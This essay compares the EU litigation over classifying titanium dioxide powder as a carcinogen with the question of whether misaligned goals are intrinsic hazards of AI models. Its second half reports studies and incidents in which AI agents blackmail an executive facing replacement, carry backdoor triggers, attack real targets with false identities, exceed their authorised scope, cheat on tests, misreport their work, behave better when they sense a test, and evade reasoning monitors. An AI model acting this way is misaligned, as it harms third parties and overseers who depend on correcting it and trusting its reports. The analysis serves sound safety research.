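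Two remarks in the official documents later helped the companies that challenged the classification. RAC had described the hazard as "non-intrinsic in a classical sense". The Commission had also attached a "Note W" to the entry, and the General Court reproduces this note in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). According to the note, the hazard arises when people inhale enough respirable dust to impair the lung's ability to clear particles. The Commission added that it meant this as a description of the toxicity, not as a criterion for classification.

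### Lung overload

Cells called alveolar macrophages swallow particles that reach the deepest parts of the lung and help to remove them. If too many particles arrive, the macrophages can't keep up. In this condition, called *lung overload*, clearance slows, dust accumulates, and the lung becomes chronically inflamed. In rats, tumours can follow. On this account, titanium dioxide damages the lung because its small particles build up there, and its chemistry contributes little.

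RAC relied heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study. Some overload was only to be expected in it, given how the tumours arise, but toxicologists regard results from excessively overloaded lungs as unreliable. RAC therefore had to estimate how full the lungs had been. What matters for this is the volume of the dust, which depends on its density:

$$\text{volume} = \frac{\text{mass}}{\text{density}}$$

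Suppose, with invented figures, that a rat's lungs hold 8 milligrams of dust. At a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, close to that of solid titanium dioxide, the dust takes up 2 cubic millimetres. But very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, with gaps between them. If the clumps are half as dense as the solid, the same 8 milligrams take up 4 cubic millimetres, and the lungs are twice as full.

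RAC used the density of unclumped particles and concluded that the overload was acceptable and the study reliable. If the clumps took up much more room than RAC assumed, the study might have been unfit to support any classification.

### The General Court's judgment, November 2022

Manufacturers, importers, users and suppliers of titanium dioxide asked the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in this case, to annul the classification. In its judgment of 23 November 2022, the court annulled it on two grounds. It held that RAC had made a manifest error by leaving the clumping out of its calculation, and that the Commission had repeated the error by relying on RAC's opinion. It also held that the powder did not have the intrinsic property of causing cancer.

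On the second ground, the General Court took "intrinsic" literally, as referring to the "properties which a substance has in and of itself". In its digest of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union lists the facts that counted against the Commission: the hazard came only from respirable particles in a certain form, physical state, size and quantity, and it appeared only when the lung was overloaded. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, reduce the reasoning to two points: cancer appears only after someone inhales a certain quantity, and it results only from inflammation caused by accumulated particles. The General Court treated both as external to the substance.

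The court also considered other classifications that take account of particle size, including those of nickel and lead powders. It thought them different because properties specific to those metals had still been decisive. It objected to the titanium dioxide classification because the size and quantity of the particles seemed to account for the whole effect. The court therefore did not rule out considering particle size in other classifications.

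### Ćapeta's opinion, February 2025

France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 6 February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta recommended that the judges set aside the General Court's judgment and send the case back. An Advocate General advises the judges before they decide, but the opinion doesn't bind them.

Ćapeta thought "intrinsic properties" should include not just a substance's chemical composition but also hazards that come from "a specific form, physical state, characteristic or use" of it. An effect could therefore be intrinsic even if it appears only after heavy inhalation or once particles accumulate. She argued that this reading fits CLP's purpose of protecting health, the international system for classifying chemicals, and the court's earlier judgments.

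How people use a substance normally belongs to exposure, but "use" has a place in the definition because CLP requires suppliers to evaluate a substance in the forms in which they sell it and can reasonably expect people to use it. If workers routinely grind a solid into dust, it makes sense to test the dust. This reading of "use" excludes how many workers inhale the dust and how often. Without that limit, the word would let almost any fact about exposure into the definition of a hazard.

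Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, objects that Ćapeta's approach moves attention from the substance to effects that many substances share. Kila is a lawyer at Fieldfisher who writes with industry in mind and calls the eventual judgment a significant win for industry. The objection still has some merit, because classifying substances one by one requires some reason to single out titanium dioxide.

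### What the Court of Justice decided

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on narrower grounds than the General Court's, so the annulment stood. It agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether RAC had used the right density, which is a scientific question. But it held that an EU authority must be able to show that it took all the relevant factors into account, and nothing in RAC's opinion showed that the committee had properly considered clumping when it chose the standard density.

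Ćapeta had drawn a different conclusion from the same document. She accepted that RAC hadn't clearly explained its choice, but thought this did not prove that it had ignored the factor. The Court of Justice in effect put the burden of proof on the authority and added that scientific uncertainty was no excuse.

The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux doubts that judges can separate method from substance so neatly. Judges who criticise RAC for neglecting clumping must already believe that clumping is relevant, which is also a scientific judgement. He is right, but seeing that clumping could change a volume takes much less expertise than saying what the density should have been.

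The Court of Justice did not decide whether the powder's effect was intrinsic. In a note to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), the court explained that the General Court had discussed the point only for completeness. The error over the study was enough to annul the classification, so the appeal judges did not need to examine the arguments about "intrinsic property". The trade magazine European Coatings wrongly reported that they had confirmed the General Court's view that titanium dioxide has no intrinsic carcinogenic properties.

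The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirms that the entry and Note W no longer apply. None of this shows that the dust is harmless. RIVM says current knowledge can't completely rule out lung tumours in people after high exposure, and it would have kept the classification as a precaution. The EU's 2022 ban on titanium dioxide in food rests on a separate finding by EFSA that damage to genetic material could not be ruled out.

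### Quantity, or the kind of dust?

That leaves the General Court's reading of "intrinsic" open to argument. Bailleux rejects the part that relies on quantity. He argues that how much of a substance people take in, and by what route, is irrelevant to a hazard classification, because hazard, unlike risk, does not depend on exposure. The need for a large dose does not support the General Court's reading either, since it only means that the powder has low potency, and potency is a property of the substance.

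Hazard and risk are easily confused in the dispute over whether the rat tumours are relevant to humans. RIVM reports two reasons for doubt: rat lungs may respond differently from human lungs, and people are unlikely to inhale enough dust to overload their lungs. If rat lungs do respond differently, the powder may not be a human carcinogen, which is an objection to the hazard classification. If people simply inhale too little dust, the hazard remains but the risk is low.

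Bailleux finds a better argument for the General Court elsewhere in its judgment. The judges observed that other poorly soluble particles of low toxicity have the same effect. If most fine dust of this type can cause tumours by overloading the lung, the cause is presumably the size of the particles and not the material. He adds that IARC classifies particulate matter in polluted air as carcinogenic whatever it consists of. On that view, the property belongs to small particles in general, so listing titanium dioxide as if it were the cause is misleading.

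Bailleux also gives an argument for the Commission's side, that labelling the powder serves the law's aim of protecting health even if other powders deserve the same label. He doesn't settle the matter and regrets that the Court of Justice did not address it. The answer matters to producers of other minerals. *Classification of TiO2 powder annulled*, a notice from the flame retardant trade body pinfa, mentions talc and mineral flame retardants as materials that regulators might otherwise classify merely because they contain small particles.

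### Fragile glasses and changed locks

Philosophers call properties like these *dispositions*, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is already fragile before anyone strikes it, because it would break if someone did. Hazards are dispositions too, so benzene is hazardous even in a sealed drum.

Philosophers disagree about whether every disposition is intrinsic. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), held roughly that they all are, so two exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature are disposed to behave alike. Jennifer McKitrick, in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), argues that some dispositions depend on the surroundings. For example, a key loses its power to open a particular front door if the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself has not changed. Weight is another of her examples, since the same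 object weighs less on the Moon.

Someone who sides with Lewis can answer that the key keeps a more general power, to open any lock of a certain design, and that only this power really belongs to the key. But both powers can be real. The key can open locks of that design wherever it is taken, while its power to open my front door also depends on which lock the door has. So it helps to state a disposition carefully before asking whether it is intrinsic.

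Fine titanium dioxide powder causes tumours when enough of it reaches a rat's lungs, and this property seems to be intrinsic. An exact duplicate of the powder would do the same in the same lungs, and changing the warehouse would make no difference. The lungs are a bit like the lock, because the same powder would be less dangerous to people if human lungs cleared dust far better than they do. But every substance's toxicity depends on its victims' biology, and human biology changes so much more slowly than locks that regulators can safely treat it as fixed.

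Whether a property is intrinsic also depends on what we take the thing to be. A solid block of titanium dioxide and a fine powder have the same chemical formula, but only the powder can build up in the lungs. Particle size is therefore not intrinsic to titanium dioxide as a chemical, though it is intrinsic to a given powder. The Commission's entry was for the powder, while the General Court looked for a property of the chemical. That probably explains more of the disagreement than any difference over the word "intrinsic".

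### Three tests

The case and the philosophy suggest three questions, which work for a chemical and can be adapted to an AI model.

The **same-conditions test** is whether an effect varies between things under the same conditions. An experimenter exposes similar animals to different materials, by the same route and in the same amount. If the results differ, the materials must differ in some way that affects the result. Fine titanium dioxide should pass when compared with particles too coarse to reach the deep lung. If two materials give the same result, that doesn't show that the surroundings are responsible, because both materials may have the property. The experimenter then needs a comparison that lacks it, such as animals breathing clean air. The experimenter also needs to be careful about what counts as the same amount, because equal masses of dust can fill a lung to different degrees,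 as RAC's calculation showed.

A property passes the **travel test** if the same trigger would still produce the effect after the thing is moved, unchanged, to new surroundings. The effect doesn't have to occur there. Fine powder in a drum in a locked store passes, because it would still overload the lungs of anyone who inhaled enough of it. The key's power to open one front door fails, because it is lost when the owner changes the lock. A dangerous concentration of solvent vapour in a badly ventilated room also fails, because it depends on ventilation that doesn't move with the solvent. The test applies only if the thing is unchanged. Powder stirred into wet paint is no longer loose dust, so the paint needs its own assessment.

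**The class test** for whether an effect belongs to one thing or to a wider class is to replace the thing with another member of the class and see whether the effect remains. If other poorly soluble dusts cause the same tumours as titanium dioxide when they fill the lung to the same degree, the effect belongs to fine dust generally. If nickel powder causes harm that an equally fine, inert powder doesn't, at least part of the effect belongs to nickel.

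The class test doesn't settle whether a property is intrinsic, since mass is intrinsic to a stone even though every other stone has mass too. European Coatings confused whether a property is intrinsic with whether other substances share it when it glossed "intrinsic" as "substance-specific", and the General Court came close to doing the same. The class test does settle how widely a rule should apply. A rule that names only titanium dioxide encourages manufacturers to switch to another dust with the same hazard, while a rule for all such dusts might cover materials that nobody has tested.

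| Property | Varies under the same conditions? | Travels with the thing? | This thing or a wider class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wine glass's fragility | Yes: a steel cup survives the same knock | Yes | Thin glassware |
| A key's power to open one front door | Yes: most other keys fail | No: it ends when the owner changes the lock | Keys with the same cut |
| Fine titanium dioxide's power to cause lung tumours in rats | Yes, compared with coarse particles; perhaps not, compared with similar fine dusts | Yes, as long as it stays a fine powder | Probably fine, poorly soluble dusts in general |

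## Testing whether misaligned goals make a model an intrinsic hazard

A misaligned goal is a stable tendency of a model to pursue ends that its developer and users did not intend. Safety researchers worry about such goals because a model with one might do harm that nobody asked for. If the goal is a hazard of the model itself, as carcinogenicity is of benzene, a regulator can test the model before release and expect the result to hold wherever people use it. Otherwise, the regulator will learn little from testing the model alone and will have to examine each product and workplace separately.

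There are three serious answers: yes, no, and yes to the extent that the model is able to act on the goal.

### Yes: the tendency is in the weights

Suppose two models get the same prompts, tools and permissions, and one regularly lies about its work while the other doesn't. The difference must come from the networks, mostly from their weights. Training put the tendency in the weights, and it stays there when nobody is running the model, as a glass stays fragile on the shelf. Anyone who copies the weights copies the tendency too, and a developer with ten thousand business customers delivers it to all of them.

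Models can be classified by their misaligned goals if tests measure how often a misaligned behaviour occurs under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a language model has learned from the writing of both honest and dishonest people, and can imitate either with the right prompt. If every tendency that some prompt can bring out counted as a property of the model, every capable model would have every misaligned goal, and the classification would be useless. Toxicologists face a similar problem because any substance is poisonous at some dose, and they deal with it by stating conditions and measuring potency. For a model, the measure could be how often it lies about its work in ordinary coding tasks, which might be 3 per cent for one model and a different rate for another.

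Whether a model is misaligned depends on what people intended, so misalignment isn't intrinsic to the model. Suppose two developers produce identical models that keep working after a user tells them to stop. One developer wanted this behaviour for a burglar alarm, so that an intruder couldn't talk it into switching itself off, and its customers know what they bought. The other wanted an office assistant. Only the office assistant is misaligned, but both models have the same tendency to carry on after a stop instruction. A classification should therefore name that behaviour and leave out the developer's intentions.

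### No: harm depends on prompts, tools and users

The best-known case for this answer is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 article by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should click on a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which isn't in the model's input, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask a model is ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful regardless of how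 anyone uses them.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right, but it is about where to put safeguards, not where the hazard is. A chemical handled under a fume hood is still hazardous, even though the safeguard is outside the chemical.

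The essay's title is about safety, which is closer to the opposite of risk than of hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about safety without showing that models lack hazards of their own.

Their argument from missing context is also weaker when a model acts without a malicious user. A model that writes one email has no information about where the link leads, but an agent that invents a false identity to get its own code accepted already has most of the relevant context. They limit the essay mainly to misuse, and say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how someone scores its work. Most of the behaviour in the experiments on misaligned goals is closer to reward hacking than to phishing.

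The programmer Simon Willison has made a similar objection about agents. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had attacked real targets. Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. He has a good point about exposure, but a predictable result can still depend on the model being tested. A wine glass dropped on a stone floor will predictably break, but a steel cup would survive the same fall. So we need to know what other models did in the same set-up.

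### Conditionally: a tendency needs a capability

On the third answer, a model is hazardous to the extent that it both tends to attempt some harm and is able to carry it out:

$$\text{chance of harm per run} = \text{chance of an attempt} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model tries to disable its monitoring software in 1 run out of 10 but succeeds in only 1 attempt out of 1,000, so it disables the software in 1 run out of 10,000. A more capable model tries in only 1 run out of 1,000 but succeeds in 9 attempts out of 10, so it disables the software in 9 runs out of 10,000. The second model is nine times as hazardous even though it tries a hundredth as often.

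If either factor is zero, so is the product. *Embedding safety in ML development* similarly argues that eliminating either the optimisation of any AI system or its influence on the world would in theory be enough for safety, but would probably be impossible in practice because weak systems are less useful than strong ones.

The formula covers only harm that the model starts itself. A capability can be hazardous without any misaligned goal, because a person can supply the goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's plan for a model with strong hacking abilities, lists misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to harm. Chemical law makes a similar distinction. A flammable liquid needs something to ignite it, whereas a pyrophoric liquid catches fire by itself within minutes of meeting air, and CLP treats both as physical hazards.

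The conditional answer is awkward because success depends on tools as well as ability. The same model may succeed nine times out of ten with internet access and never without it, so its hazard seems to depend on exposure after all. Toxicologists fix the species and the route of exposure before they measure potency, and AI assessors would likewise have to fix a standard set of tools.

A misaligned model also deserves attention even if it is weak. The hazard may be slight, but if the developer trains a stronger successor by the same method, the misaligned goals may reappear in a model that can act on them.

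### Flawed code and broad misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) provides clear evidence that training can put a harmful tendency into a model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

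As a control, the team fine-tuned a model on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. In another control, the assistant supplied equally insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed, and that model also stayed aligned on the main questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong, although the tendency was still in the weights.

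Other researchers have since produced the effect with different training data and models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments that replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models, which come from three companies. A single *rank-1 adapter*, about the smallest add-on to a model's weights that researchers use, was enough to produce it. The misaligned models could still refuse plainly harmful requests, so the training had not simply broken their safeguards.

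In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get misaligned answers, so the model that a customer starts from also affects the result. They also found that the fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which would help to explain why fine-tuning on code leads to misaligned answers to questions about power.

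These experiments do well on the tests from the titanium dioxide case. Under the same conditions, models with different training answer the same questions differently. The tendency stays with the fine-tuned weights when they are copied, because they would give the same kinds of answers on anyone's computer, and the trigger-phrase models show that it can go unnoticed. On the class test, the effect occurs in language models generally after this sort of training, so singling out GPT-4o would be misleading.

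The harm, however, is slight, because the model has only written that it would crush its opponents. The 20 per cent figure is also not an estimate for ordinary conversation, because the researchers picked the eight questions.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models do when given the means to act. Its researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers deliberately left the models few other options, so these rates are weak evidence of how models would behave in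 an ordinary office.

Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 was told to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, tests understate the hazard, in this case perhaps by a factor of eight.

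That reading is uncertain because the experimenters sorted runs into "real" and "test" by what the model wrote, rather than assigning them at random. Whatever made the model write "this is a test" in some runs may also have changed its behaviour for reasons unrelated to that belief. A run heading towards a harmless reply might also be more likely to include a remark that the emails looked contrived. A better experiment would keep the email story the same and change only the clues about whether it is real.

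The same-conditions test gives a clear result at the top and bottom of the range, since models in the same scenario had different rates. The class test suggests a problem that extends beyond any one product. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces in an appendix Anthropic's summary, which reports at least some willingness to do harm in systems from every major provider it tested. Anthropic also said it knew of no case in real deployment at the time.

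The travel test, which keeps the trigger the same and changes the surroundings, is harder to apply. A laboratory rat breathes dust the same way whether or not it is in an experiment. But if the trigger depends partly on how the model interprets its situation, a laboratory test can't reproduce that trigger when the model recognises that it is being tested.

### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in September 2026. The set-up was a simulated cybersecurity test in which some targets were in scope and others weren't. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the environment as isolated from the internet, and reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed an unauthorised attack. AISI counted how often each model completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means getting malicious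 code into software that other people rely on. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports, the figures were:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | none |

Help Net Security adds that Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test explicitly to certain local systems. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

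Since the conditions were the same and the rates were very different, the difference must lie in the models. But it could be a difference in skill rather than propensity, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it. For example, if both models had attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent, the published figures would be the same with no difference in propensity.

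A skill gap that large is believable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI exercise, Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. AISI also found that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned activity, including creating fake identities, at a higher rate than the older models, and some of these take less skill than a full attack. The comparison would be easier to interpret if it separated runs with no attempt from runs with a failed attempt.

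OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation covering 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, though Astra looked for passwords and other credentials more often.

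Both results can be correct. Astra may respect limits better in routine work and worse in a difficult hacking exercise where the permitted routes have failed. If so, which model has the greater propensity to overstep its limits depends on the conditions, much as one metal may resist acid better and another heat. This makes it difficult to give a model a single alignment score, but its tendency under each set of conditions could still be a property of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges in a change log that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI considers the main limitation of its simulation to be that Astra may have recognized it as a simulation.

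### 122 runs with live internet access

The incident that Willison found unsurprising began as a routine comparison of two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which agents practise attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models in July 2026, with internet access and the developers' filters turned off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

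| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

(AISI gives the totals and the fact that Sol's two actions came from a single run. The other figures follow by subtraction and division.)

A gap as wide as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 if all the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so some of the nine runs may have led to others. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity.

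Several features of the set-up encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI also notes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but had no rules for using the open internet. Neither fact fully explains what happened, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Five models also did not overstep in 44 runs, though some may have been too weak to think of it.

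Willison's explanation is about half right. AISI's choices determined what the agents could reach, but the models differed in how they used that access.

Lesser rule-breaking is spread much more evenly across models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in other AISI cyber tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 and Sol had similar rates, at 11.4 and 12.6 per cent, although GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in the Astra simulation. The class test therefore gives different results for different behaviours. Cheating on hard tasks looks like a general property of current models, while sustained deception of outsiders has so far been found in only a few.

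Taken together, the studies do on the three tests as follows.

| Finding | Varies under the same conditions? | Travels with the model? | This model or a wider class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after training on flawed code | Yes: training on secure code doesn't produce them | Yes, even when only a trigger phrase brings them out | Language models with this kind of training |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's invented company | Yes, though most leading models did it | Unclear: much rarer when the model wrote that it was being tested | Models from every major provider tested |
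| Completed attacks in AISI's simulation | Yes, but capability may explain part of the gap | Unclear: OpenAI's tests reverse the order | Astra, and Sol to a lesser degree |
| Action against real people in AISI's live runs | Yes, although prompts and runs were not uniform | Unclear outside permissive tests | Mostly Mythos 5 |

### If training can remove it

Developers can train some of these tendencies away, but a tendency can be intrinsic without being permanent. A glassmaker can toughen a glass by heating it and cooling it quickly, yet its earlier fragility was still a property of the glass. A property that can be removed by changing the thing itself is intrinsic unless changing the surroundings is also enough to remove it. In that case, as with the key and the lock, it fails the travel test.

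*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how far training can reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. The researchers were agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve on the score in the next round. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on test questions.

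For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{old score}}$$

A model that goes from 40 to 70 per cent honest answers has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the team used a geometric mean to combine the shares closed on each, which penalises neglect of any one. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a zero on any benchmark makes the score zero.

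On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods that damaged general ability did not count. The gains generally held up in simulated conversations of several turns and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised a single benchmark, however, the improvement did not carry over, so the model had apparently learned only to do well on that benchmark. This is a good reason to distrust a developer's claim that training has fixed a problem when the only evidence cited is one benchmark.

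The process used automated researchers that cost about $4 an hour each, while Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour to the human researchers who supplied ideas for comparison. If removing a known tendency costs this little, a regulator could reasonably expect developers to do it before release.

The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, and researchers already knew how to measure these failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to check, an automated programme may produce convincing work with undetected errors, leaving its developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned. Chen and colleagues encountered a related problem when they found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 of the agents' research trajectories, including training data built to imitate the benchmarks. They excluded those results.

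Further training may restore a hazard that earlier training removed. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make an aligned model misaligned. According to a summary on AISI's blog, AISI found a comparable weakness in a safeguard for biology models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked, but the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Chemical suppliers face a similar problem with substances that can decompose or react violently unless they contain a stabiliser. CLP generally lists these in their stabilised form, and a supplier who sells one without the stabiliser has to say so on the label. Similarly, a developer that publishes the weights of a retrained model should report what happens after someone tries to undo the training.

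### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to the user.

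These are all propensities. OpenAI didn't object that the model was too capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than before at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. The same training pressure might explain both changes, since a model that pushes past obstacles will sometimes push past ones that somebody put there on purpose. This is a guess, and OpenAI said it would look for the cause.

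The company also treated the problem as a flaw in the model that training could correct. It kept the underlying base model for later versions and planned to reward the right behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If OpenAI had thought the problem lay in particular tools or customers, it could have released the model with fewer permissions.

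Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which made the tests less reliable.

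The decision is useful but limited evidence about intrinsic hazards. It shows that a developer can find a propensity in testing and act on it before any customer is exposed, but not that the propensity would have caused harm. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, because a model that misreports its work is a poor product. The standard also depended partly on exposure, since Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

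### Behaviour and goals

All of these studies measure what models do. Whether a model has a misaligned goal is a separate question, and the answer is less clear than headlines about deception and blackmail suggest.

According to AISI, the agent in its live runs acted as it did to complete the task it had been set. If so, it pursued the goal AISI intended by means AISI didn't intend. Similarly, an employee who forges a signature to meet a deadline has done something seriously wrong, but may have the same goal as the employer. We can't tell from the runs whether the model's real goal was to finish the task by any means, which nobody intended, or whether it merely lacked a firm enough habit of stopping.

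Betley and colleagues' models, by contrast, give answers about misaligned goals, such as ruling over people, but answering questions is not the same as pursuing those goals. Fine-tuning may have made the models more likely to write as a malicious character without giving them any stable goal.

Anthropic's summary attributes the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning", which is more than its data show. Its researchers relied on the models' written reasoning, which in many runs did include an assessment of the threat. But written reasoning is also output, and it may not show what produced the action. OpenAI's safety overview gives a further reason for caution, since it reports that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so.

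What a model believes is real also matters. AISI doesn't yet know when its agent understood that it was dealing with actual people, or how far it believed the exercise was fictional. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four other incidents in 2026 in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A tendency to attack simulated targets differs from a tendency to attack people, but both do the same damage if the simulation is actually connected to the internet.

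To find evidence of a goal, a researcher would first block one route to a suspected end and see whether the model takes another. The researcher would then change the assigned task and see whether the model still works towards the same end. AISI's agent arguably did take another route. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Nobody gave it a different task to see whether it would still try to get malicious code into that project, and it seems unlikely that it would have.

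Regulators could classify a model as a hazard without deciding whether it has misaligned goals. They could list a measured tendency to exceed authorised limits, just as they could list fine titanium dioxide powder without agreeing on exactly how it causes tumours. Goals would matter for predicting the model's behaviour. If exceeding limits is a bad habit, training against it in enough varied situations should reduce it generally. If it serves a stable goal, blocking one form of it may lead to others, and a model that can recognise tests might behave well only in them.

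### Which answer the evidence favours

The evidence favours the conditional answer. There is strong evidence for one part of that answer, that harmful tendencies can be stored in the weights, because Betley and colleagues changed the training while keeping the questions the same, and other teams found the same effect in other models. This rules out the strict version of "no", that harm depends entirely on prompts, tools and users. The findings are consistent with most of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, since even a well-aligned model would write a persuasive email for a fraudster.

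The case for multiplying propensity by capability rests more on logic than on measurement, since no experiment here varied the two separately. The Astra comparison is consistent with the formula but can't show how much each factor contributed. A convincing test would compare several versions of one base model, trained to be equally capable but to differ in how readily they overstep their limits. It would run every version in several settings, including some with no clues that the model is being tested.

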